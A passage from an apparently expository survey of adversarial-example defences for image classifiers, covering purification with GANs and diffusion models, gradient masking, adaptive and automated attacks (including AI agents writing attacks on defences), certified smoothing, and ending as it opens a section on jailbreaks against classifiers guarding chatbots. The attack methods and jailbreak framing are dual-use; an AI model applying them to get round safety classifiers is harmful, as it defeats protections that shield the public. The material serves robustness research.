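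max over z, z′ of L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))), with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε.

Here C is the classifier, ε is the perturbation budget and η is the largest allowed distance between an input and its purified version. If an attacker moves an image by ε, and the purifier moves the original and the altered image by at most η each, the two purified images are at most 2η + ε apart. The search therefore covers every failure of such a purifier, including those caused by the purifier's own poor search.

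An attack on a given test image is more constrained, so Jalal and colleagues modified the method for Defense-GAN. They searched for one code whose picture was close to the test image, and averaged the classifier's loss over 100 small random changes to that picture. These changes imitate the errors in Defense-GAN's search, so the attack still works when the search returns a slightly different picture.

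| Evaluation of Defense-GAN on MNIST | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Samangouei and colleagues, white-box attacks | 91.6–98.9% |
| Athalye and colleagues, BPDA | 55% |
| Jalal and colleagues, original search settings | 5% |
| Jalal and colleagues, search settings of Athalye and colleagues | 3% |

The attacks behind the last two rows could make a total ℓ2 change of up to about 4.0, which is large enough to turn 16 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, so some may have altered the digit itself. Still, the idealised attack needed an average change of only about 2.1, so the defence would probably look weak under a smaller limit too.

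### Training on the pairs

Jalal and colleagues also used their pairs as training data, so the generator supplied examples instead of filtering inputs. They started with an adversarially trained MNIST classifier and found 50 pairs on which its answers differed. They took one small training step to bring its answers on each pair closer together, ran five more passes of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated this about ten times. The pairs need no labels, because the classifier is only trained to give similar answers within each pair.

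Accuracy under 40-step PGD, in per cent, was:

| Training | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | ℓ2 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.93 | 76.09 |
| TRADES | 91.88 | 69.59 |
| Adversarial training with pairs | 96.26 | 95.21 |

All three classifiers were trained for a budget of 1.5. At a budget of 2.5, the first two lose 14 to 22 points, but the third, in the last row, loses only one. Such a small drop is suspicious because it is a typical symptom of gradient masking, and PGD was the only attack in the comparison. The gain at 1.5 may well be real, but it needs a test with a stronger attack. The pairs also had to be used sparingly, because with too many the classifier could overfit to the generator's flaws and guess at random on real digits.

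### Connected codes and separate classes

Even a very good generator may be unsuitable for purification if its codes form a single connected set. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) points out that a continuous function cannot split a connected set into separate pieces. Suppose that realistic frogs and realistic trucks form two separate sheets. As we move gradually from a code that produces a frog to one that produces a truck, the picture also changes gradually, so it must at some point cross the empty space between the sheets.

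The generator's range therefore contains bridges between the classes, made of pictures that are neither frogs nor trucks. The decision boundary has to cross every bridge. If an attacker alters a picture of a frog to move it towards a bridge, the closest picture in the generator's range may lie on that bridge, and the purifier will return that picture as if it were realistic.

Jang and colleagues prove a version of this for codes drawn from a mixture of Gaussian clouds. If the mixture has fewer clouds than the data have separate pieces, the region where generated pictures are reasonably common has a different number of pieces from the corresponding region of real data. The generator therefore produces some pictures at a higher density than the real distribution has there. The proof assumes that the classes are far apart compared with the noise in the data, and it doesn't show how often an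 attacker can reach a bridge.

The natural remedy is to use at least as many clouds of codes as there are separate pieces, or a separate generator for each class. But a class may consist of several pieces, and nobody knows how many pieces real photographs form. Using one generator per class also requires choosing a generator for an input whose class is in doubt.

### DiffPure

Diffusion models brought purification to more complicated images. DiffPure, the defence in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), doesn't search for a code:

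1. Add random noise to the input, up to a chosen level t*.
2. Let a diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps.
3. Classify the result.

In the most common type of diffusion model, the noisy picture is

x_t = √ā · x + √(1 − ā) · noise,

where ā falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. The noise should drown out the attacker's changes, and the model should then rebuild a realistic picture from what is left.

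The choice of t* is a compromise. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem from the DiffPure paper that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. But too much noise also destroys the content, so the model may turn an image of a frog into a realistic image of a truck.

Moderate noise hides less of an attack than its effect on the picture suggests. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per value makes the picture very grainy, but it mostly averages out along the attack's direction, where clean and attacked images are still about seven standard deviations apart. The defence therefore depends on the denoising model removing what remains of the attack.

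The DiffPure paper reports 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, using a WRN-28-10 classifier with no adversarial training. It also reports that the method is too slow for real-time use and cannot handle colour corruptions.

### How wrong gradients inflated the results

An attacker who wants to use DiffPure's true gradient must differentiate through the whole denoising chain. Each step runs a large neural network, and the usual method stores the network's intermediate results from every step, so memory use grows with the length of the chain. Long chains can also make gradients unstable. If each of 100 steps shrank the gradient by a tenth, only 0.003% of it would remain. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness as the reasons earlier attacks had failed on diffusion purifiers.

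The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards in time to recover the gradient. It describes the result as the full gradient, but *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) calls it an approximation and argues that it made the attack too weak.

MEFA computes the exact gradient using checkpointing. As the purifier runs, MEFA saves only the picture after each denoising step and the random noise used in that step. It then works backwards from the last step, rerunning each step from the saved data, computing its gradient and discarding the intermediate results before moving to the previous one. This roughly doubles the computing time, but the graphics processor holds the intermediate results of only one step at a time. In a test on another purifier, the usual method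 ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while MEFA could handle 1,500.

Du and colleagues combined these gradients with EOT over 20 random purifications at each attack step. For DiffPure with a WRN-28-10 at 8/255, the successive results were:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adjoint method, as DiffPure's designers reported | 70.64% |
| DiffAttack, as its designers reported | 46.88% |
| DiffAttack, rechecked with 50 purifications per image | 61.57% |
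| BPDA with EOT | 86.08% |
| MEFA | 42.75% |

BPDA, which broke PixelDefend, hardly affects DiffPure, presumably because it treats the purifier as if it did nothing, which is too crude for a diffusion model that redraws much of the picture. The gap between attacks is even wider for a purifier that makes 1,500 small random moves towards more probable images. Du and colleagues trained a version of this purifier with smooth gradients, and it kept 49.80% accuracy under BPDA but 6.08% under MEFA.

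The two DiffAttack figures show that an evaluation can also make a defence look too weak. According to Du and colleagues, earlier evaluations could count an image as broken after a single failed purification. If the purifier fails on an image 5% of the time and the attack checks once at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one failure is 99.4%. Du and colleagues instead wait until the attack is finished, then average the classifier's scores over 50 fresh purifications of the attacked image. This measures the averaged defence more fairly, although a deployed system that purifies each input only once does give an attacker repeated chances.

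The MEFA result comes from 510 images, so its margin of error from sampling alone is roughly four points either way. Du and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images. At 4/255, they cut DiffPure's accuracy from the reported 40.93% to 22% with a ResNet-50, and from 44.39% to 34% with a larger network.

Two other teams had already questioned DiffPure's results. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, developed an attack on DiffPure and proposed a new purifier that adds and removes noise several times. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, quote Lee and Kim's ImageNet results at an attack budget of 4/255 as 38.71% accuracy under attack for DiffPure and 42.15% for the new purifier. They object that Lee and Kim tested the new purifier only with the attack designed for DiffPure. When Räber, Aczel and colleagues ran their own small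 test at twice that budget, the new purifier's accuracy was about 20%.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis et al., 2025) tested purifiers with a majority vote over several purified copies of each image. Its attack limits how different the altered image looks according to a perceptual measure, rather than how much each colour value changes, so the results aren't directly comparable with those at 8/255.

DiffPure provides some robustness, since its classifier would have almost none on its own. But its 42.75% accuracy is far below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, and is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. The gap is smaller at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where DiffPure reaches 77.65% under MEFA and the best adversarially trained network reaches 84.97%.

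### Newer purifiers

Nguyen and colleagues want to use more noise without losing the content of the picture. Their purifier, NADD, adds noise during both halves of the process and repeatedly corrects the picture so that it ends up in a ring around the input. The ring's outer edge keeps a picture of a frog from turning into a picture of something else, while the inner edge keeps the result from staying so close to the attacked input that the classifier makes the same mistake.

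NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients through it. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, it achieved 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, about two points more than the best earlier purifier, and took 1.08 seconds per image instead of 47. They call this accuracy a record for both adversarial training and purification, but RobustBench's leading ImageNet classifier, a much larger network, reaches 59.68%.

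Räber and colleagues studied purifiers that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's changes. Some of these models aim to match the original closely, while others fill in plausible new detail, such as the texture of leaves, to make the result more realistic. CRDR, one of the compression models they tested, has an adjustable level of realism. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, in per cent, under ten-step attacks at 4/255:

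| Compression model | Clean | True gradients | BPDA, purifier ignored | BPDA, trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 8.72 | 18.70 | 5.19 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 16.30 | 39.36 | 28.96 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

Hyperprior clearly shows gradient masking. Its true gradients help an attacker no more than random noise does, but an attack that uses a trained stand-in breaks it almost completely. For CRDR, the strongest of these attacks uses the true gradients. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a purifier harder to attack, and that it does so without hiding the gradients.

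But ten attack steps were far too few to measure this robustness. With 400 steps, on a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy under attack fell from 36.10% to 19.22% for the high-realism version of CRDR and from 16.24% to 7.68% for the low-realism version. The high-realism version starts with higher clean accuracy, but it also keeps a larger share of it under attack, 31% compared with 17%. Realism does seem to help, though the remaining robustness is modest. CRDR also didn't help adversarially trained models. When Räber and colleagues put it in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, all of them became less accurate.

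Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed attacks against one fast diffusion purifier and tried them on eight others, including simple filters, JPEG compression and DiffPure. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at 4/255, without access to the target purifier. The classifier was the same throughout, which favours the attacker, but the purifiers evidently share many weaknesses.

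Purifiers look better when the attacker hasn't prepared for one at all. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used diffusion purifiers to clean the pictures of web pages from which an AI agent chooses products. The attackers knew the agent's model but not its defence, and could change a product photo by up to 64/255, enough to be visible. With a diffusion purifier, the agent was 85.0% accurate on 60 attacked pages. With JPEG compression, added noise or coarser colours, it was at most 40.0% accurate when these defences were set to reduce clean accuracy no more than the purifier did.

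Clean accuracy also depended on how the purifier handled large images. Shrinking each image to the diffusion model's usual 256 × 256 pixels lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points on questions about text in photographs, while purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points. This makes purification a plausible defence against attacks prepared in advance for the model without a purifier, but resisting those attacks is a much weaker requirement than worst-case robustness.

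### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model can also label an image itself, with no separate classifier behind it. Chen and colleagues (2023) explore this in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. The method needs a model that can denoise an image on the assumption that it shows a given class. It adds noise to the input, asks the model to predict that noise once for each class, and chooses the class with the smallest average error:

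label = the y that minimises the average of ‖noise − predicted noise(x_t, t, y)‖².

If the picture shows a frog, a model should predict the noise better when given the label "frog" than when given "truck". The error for each label approximates how improbable the picture is for that class, so the method compares how well each class fits the whole image.

Each noise prediction here is a separate run of the network, not a step in a long denoising chain, so an attacker can compute the gradients one at a time and add them up, using EOT to handle the randomness. The method doesn't guarantee robustness, because the noise predictor is also a neural network and can be wrong on unrealistic inputs. It also takes a lot of compute. With 100 noise samples per class, a direct implementation runs the network 1,000 times for each CIFAR-10 image and 100,000 times for each ImageNet image.

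### A proved radius

Randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, does give a guarantee, but it normally needs a classifier trained on noisy images. Denoised smoothing avoids this by putting a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, use a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. The procedure resembles DiffPure, but it needs only one denoising step, and the majority vote makes a proof possible.

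Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. If p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The proof is short. A change of length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the winning label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

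With σ = 0.5 and 90% agreement, R is 0.64, more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as one function and makes no assumptions about either, so it covers every attack within the radius, and gradient masking can't affect it. The user must estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

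The radius is much less useful for ℓ∞ budgets. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so with σ = 0.5 the guarantee would require 99.975% of noisy copies to agree. Even if all 10,000 copies in a sample agreed, the proven radius would be only about 1.6 at 99.9% confidence. ImageNet is far harder because a budget of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 image allows a length of 6.1. With σ = 1, a proof at that length would need more than ten billion copies, all in agreement.

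More noise increases the radius for a given level of agreement, but it also destroys more of the picture, so the copies agree less and clean accuracy falls. Each certified answer also takes thousands of runs of the denoiser and the classifier. The theorem proves only that changes within the radius won't change the label, so if the vote labels an unusual frog a truck, the certificate applies to that wrong label.

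## Why do attackers who adapt to a defence so often break it?

Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST fell from more than 91% in its designers' tests to 3% in a later one, and DiffPure's on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% to 42.75%. Most defences that outsiders have re-examined, not only purifiers like these, turned out to be much weaker than their papers reported. Part of the reason is geometric, since attackers search for errors and searching finds far more of them than sampling does. Attackers also act after the defender can no longer change anything. In addition, designers usually test their own defences, often with attacks that the defence happens to disable.

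### Searching and sampling

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Every input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. They trained a network on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes when tested on another 20 million.

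Then they ran PGD against it, pulling the point back onto its own sphere after every step to keep it on the data manifold. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

For the inner sphere, they also prove a limit that holds for any classifier. If the classifier mislabels a share μ of an n-dimensional sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

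Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The best a classifier can do is to gather all its errors in one round cap, like the ice around a pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with a tiny share of the surface has to reach almost that far.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply similar reasoning to pictures. Suppose that a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the copies of a picture with random noise of standard deviation σ. Its nearest error is then at an ℓ2 distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). The table works out both formulas, with σ = 0.1 for the pictures:

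| Random error rate | Sphere of radius 1: average distance to nearest error, at most | Linear picture classifier: distance to nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is typically 5.54 away from the original. Even if the classifier gets only one in a billion of these copies wrong, the nearest error is nine times closer than that. The noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so it moves the picture only about 0.1 towards the boundary, while an attacker who follows the gradient puts the whole change in that direction.

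An error at 0.60 would be just outside the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so an error rate of one in a billion under noise does give some protection. With σ = 0.05, however, the same error rate allows an error at 0.30, which is inside the budget. Real networks also make errors far more often than one in a billion. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images with σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

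The formula is for linear classifiers, but it predicted the distance to the nearest error fairly well for several real networks. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 from the photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189, while the noisy copies were about 31 away. An adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

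Another of Gilmer and colleagues' networks is almost perfect on average but wrong in most directions. It computes a weighted sum of squares, Σ αᵢzᵢ², where the zᵢ are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and compares the sum with 1. It is right everywhere only if all 500 weights are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the weights were outside this range. A random point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so the mistakes average out and the sum comes out right. An attacker can cause an error by choosing a point with most of its length on a coordinate whose weight is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues give two different estimates of such networks' error rate on random points, 10^−11 and 10^−20, both too low for any test set to reveal.

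With 50 million training points, the same network got every weight right and had no errors. This is encouraging for generated data, but the network's form matched the task exactly and the samples came from the true distribution. Ordinary training also doesn't optimise for zero errors. When the researchers started a network from a perfect solution, further training kept lowering the average loss, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps.

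Like the test set, a generator that samples at random would probably miss errors this rare, even if it produced 50 million perfect samples.

### The attacker moves second

In rock-paper-scissors, whoever shows a hand first loses. A defender has to release a classifier before anyone can attack it, and the attacker can study it for as long as necessary. Write L(θ, a) for the loss that an attack a causes to a defence θ. Then

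max over a of [ min over θ of L(θ, a) ] ≤ min over θ of [ max over a of L(θ, a) ].

When the attacker sees the defence before choosing an attack, the defender's loss is at least as large as when the defender sees the attack first. A defence can therefore stop every attack that existed when it was designed and still fail against a later one. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can.

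*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of how much an attacker can gain by adapting to a defence. A detector called The Odds are Odd adds random noise to an input and checks how much the classifier's scores shift. Standard attacks leave a picture either very close to the decision boundary, where noise changes the answer, or classified with abnormally high confidence. Both signs reveal the attack, and the detector's designers reported catching 71.4% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255.

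Tramèr and colleagues designed their attack to satisfy the detector's rule. They took a real image from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's scores. The altered images fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A version of the detector that takes more computation, because it uses ten sources of noise, caught 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, fewer than the unaltered images it flags by mistake.

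### Tests that the defence disables

Designers can run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but they often choose the wrong attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn in their 2019 guidelines that researchers tuned existing attacks and their default settings on older defences, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work poorly on a new one.

Athalye and colleagues re-examined the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. Nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, in part. These are some of the drops in accuracy:

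| Defence | Data | Designers' result | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding images from clean patches, and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of on/off switches, so a small change in colour usually flips no switch and the attacker has no gradient to follow. In the designers' own tests, images made to fool a different network lowered the combined defence's accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack left it at 80%, a warning that the direct attack was too weak. Averaging the gradient over random draws was enough to break random resizing, although its designers had dismissed an attack covering many possible resizings as "computationally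 impossible".

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all with adaptive tests, and broke or substantially weakened every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. The designers acknowledged that the attacks worked in every case but one, where they didn't reply.

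One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient is valid only very close to the point where it is computed. The designers used 20 to 40 attack steps and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% with a 100-step attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step.

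This defence left the classifier less robust than ordinary adversarial training alone, which lets a similar network classify roughly half its images correctly under attack. Thermometer encoding also reduced robustness. In both cases the designers trained against an attack that their own defence had disabled, and the classifier learned to resist only that attack.

The nine ICLR defences were close to a complete set for one conference, whereas Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their 100% isn't an estimate for all defences. But they did report on every defence they initially selected. They also say that the underlying techniques may have some merit, even though the evidence for them failed.

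A quick test with random noise might have exposed some of these failures earlier. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken and found that none improved accuracy in random noise. If a defence moves the nearest errors further away, random noise should hit them less often. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is one exception, since it resists small changes but does no better in noise.

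### What adversarial training did differently

Two of the nine ICLR defences kept their reported accuracy, and both were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' classifier kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The other defence, which trains one network on attacks computed against an earlier network, kept 15% accuracy at half that budget.

Adversarial training leaves the gradient usable and trains the classifier on attacks designed against it as it changes. Attackers can still adapt after release, because the weights are then fixed, but by that point the classifier has been trained on a long series of these attacks.

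Mądry and colleagues' original claim was also modest, at 46% rather than 80%, and they ran the usual checks for hidden gradients. Hundreds of papers on defences had appeared by early 2019, but this defence was the only one Ford and colleagues knew of whose robustness a third party had confirmed.

Even so, adversarial training can hide gradients by accident. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained MNIST classifiers on three kinds of attack at once. The classifiers learned threshold filters, which ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. The slope is zero below the threshold, so the gradient doesn't show that making a dark pixel much brighter would change the answer. The classifiers appeared to resist gradient attacks until Tramèr and Boneh used methods that need no gradient. Accuracy against all three kinds of attack was then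 only about 52%.

### Outside the trained budget

Adversarial training protects against the changes that its attack is allowed to make. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave the attacker a generative model and dropped the budget altogether. Their GAN draws a picture g(z, y) from a random code z and a requested class y. To make a picture of class y that the classifier f assigns to a wrong class t, they searched for a code that minimises

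−log f(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · (distance from a random starting code) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y)).

The first term rewards fooling the classifier. The second keeps the search near its random start so that it doesn't produce the same picture every time. In the third, c is a separate classifier trained with the GAN, and it must still label the picture as class y.

No original image vouches for the label here, so they asked people. Five paid workers labelled each picture, and the attack succeeded only if the majority chose the requested class. On ordinary MNIST digits, this procedure gave the right label 99.6% of the time. The table compares the results with attacks that stay within a pixel budget, in per cent:

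| Classifier | Data | Success within a pixel budget | Success of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, method of Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | at most 35.0 | 86.6 |
| Certified, method of Wong and Kolter | MNIST | at most 5.8 | 88.8 |
| Adversarially trained, Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 10.4 | 85.2 |
| Adversarially trained | SVHN | 59.9 | 84.2 |
| Adversarially trained | CelebA (faces, male or female) | 20.5 | 91.1 |

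For the certified classifiers, 88.8% is the share of pictures that people accepted as the requested digit, out of those that had already fooled the classifier. It isn't the share of realistic digits that the classifier mislabels. The pictures also don't break the certificates, which cover only small changes to existing images. But they show that an attacker who can choose any picture can find realistic errors almost on demand.

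When workers saw one of the artificial pictures next to a real digit, they picked out the artificial one 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out PGD's pictures 92.9% of the time when its budget was large enough for the attack to succeed equally often.

These errors lie on or near the manifold, so extra generated data ought to fix them, and to some extent it can. According to *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), adversarial training on Song and colleagues' images quickly stops their attack, because the GAN stays the same and the classifier can learn to label the images the search can find. In the same paper, adversarial training fails to stop an attack whose generator is trained against the target classifier. Training on one generator's output covers only the range of that generator, so an attacker can switch to another.

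An attacker can also keep the original picture and change it in a way that the defender didn't train for. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, on ℓ1 changes, or on whichever of the two did more damage to each image. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and their budget of about 7.8 would let an attacker turn seven colour values from zero to full brightness. Accuracy on 1,000 test images, in per cent, was:

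| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on both kinds of attack works reasonably well, but accuracy against each is about five points lower than for a classifier trained on that kind alone. Rotating the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to three pixels did even more damage, reducing the accuracy of the classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks to about 9%. A classifier trained on rotations and shifts kept 82.5% accuracy against them but 0% against ℓ∞ attacks. One trained on both kept 65.7% when the attacker could choose either, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change.

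Tramèr and Boneh prove that in one simple setting no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. One input value is either +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. Another d values are mostly noise, but each leans slightly towards the label, by an amount η that shrinks like 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift all the weak values at once until they point to the other class. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong value. Relying on the strong value exposes a classifier to the ℓ1 attack, while relying on the weak ones exposes it to the ℓ∞ attack, and every classifier's average error over the two is at least 50%. Photographs contain more varied evidence, as the 61.1% in the table shows, so the theorem explains why there is a trade-off but not how large it must be.

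Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that MultiRobustBench tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and that the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose among them. Any such figure depends heavily on the strongest settings tested, because adding an attack can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points below the average over several kinds of change.

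With generated samples, the attack used in training still determines which changes the classifier learns to resist. Even the record CIFAR-10 results for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets come from separate networks.

### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) tested that claim by collecting the reusable parts of published adaptive attacks and having a program search for a good combination against each defence. The program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, and was about as strong or stronger on the other 14. So part of the work of adapting an attack can be automated, at least when the defence's weakness resembles one that somebody has exploited before.

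Language models can in principle read a defence's paper and code and write an attack on it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this in *AutoAdvExBench*, where an AI agent receives both and has to produce images that fool the defended classifier. They filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code, and got the code for 46 of them to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 more from a self-study course. These are real defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

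An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. Another agent, with a stronger model, succeeded on 54% and 21% respectively. Giving the agents a published paper that explained how to break a defence hardly helped. This suggests that they struggled less with finding the weakness than with using untidy research code, which the researchers themselves could not get working in most of the 211 cases.

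Those models are now old, and I know of no published rerun with 2026 models, so the 21% is best taken as a lower bound. In a related task, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents working without human help devised algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

Talluri's AUTO-ART, from April 2026, automates the evaluation instead. It packages more than 50 attacks and screens each classifier for hidden gradients before running the attacks that need the most compute. A quick robustness score, about 30 times faster than a full attack, ranks models much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81. The two agree on about nine pairs of models in ten, which is good enough to discard weak defences but not to order the top of a leaderboard, where entries differ by fractions of a point. The screening was right in 92% of the cases where it flagged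 hidden gradients, but this figure doesn't show how many cases it missed. Popovic and colleagues also object to treating such symptoms as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise.

Fixed collections of attacks have the same limitation, however large they are. Talluri cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by correcting for one part of the loss outweighing another.

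### Do worst-case tests exaggerate the danger?

Most real attackers can't download the classifier they want to fool. *Beware the Black-Box*, a 2020 study of nine defences, examines whether defences that fail against white-box attackers could still work against weaker ones, a question that, according to the paper, the field has mostly ignored.

Some evidence supports this view. Song and colleagues showed five other MNIST classifiers the pictures that had fooled the network of Mądry and colleagues every time. Those classifiers labelled 77% to 95% of the pictures correctly, or 63% to 85% when the attack could also add pixel noise. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best attacks that rely on a substitute network typically succeed less than half the time.

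Breaking a defence can also take a lot of computation. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All computed about two million gradients per image, whereas a ten-step PGD attack needs ten. A defence that makes every attack take a thousand times as much computation may be worth having against spammers, even if it has no robust accuracy in the strict sense.

Athalye and colleagues reject attack time as a measure of robustness, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. They are right about how to measure robustness, though an operator deciding what to deploy may reasonably care about the extra time. But the extra effort an attack requires tends not to last, because somebody has to work out how to attack a defence only once, and automation is making that step easier. Attacks designed for one diffusion purifier also worked on eight other purifiers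 80% of the time.

Hiding a classifier's internals from attackers also protects it less than it seems to. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks that use only the final label can do as well as gradient attacks if they run for long enough. An operator can limit queries, but then the protection comes from that limit and not from the classifier.

Worst-case tests are also lenient because they allow the attacker only small changes of one kind. The rotation attack that left an ℓ∞-trained classifier with about 9% accuracy doesn't need the classifier's weights or gradients. It tries small rotations and shifts one after another until one works.

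## Does the idea work for text classifiers that guard language models?

Companies that offer chatbots often use classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. Such a classifier needs many examples of requests that few people send, so its designers can have a language model write them. This is now the main practical use of generated data to fill a classifier's gaps.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a guarded model to answer a question it should refuse. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every question in a field such as chemical weapons. Someone without training would need many correct answers in a row to do serious harm, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful to them.

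### How text differs from images

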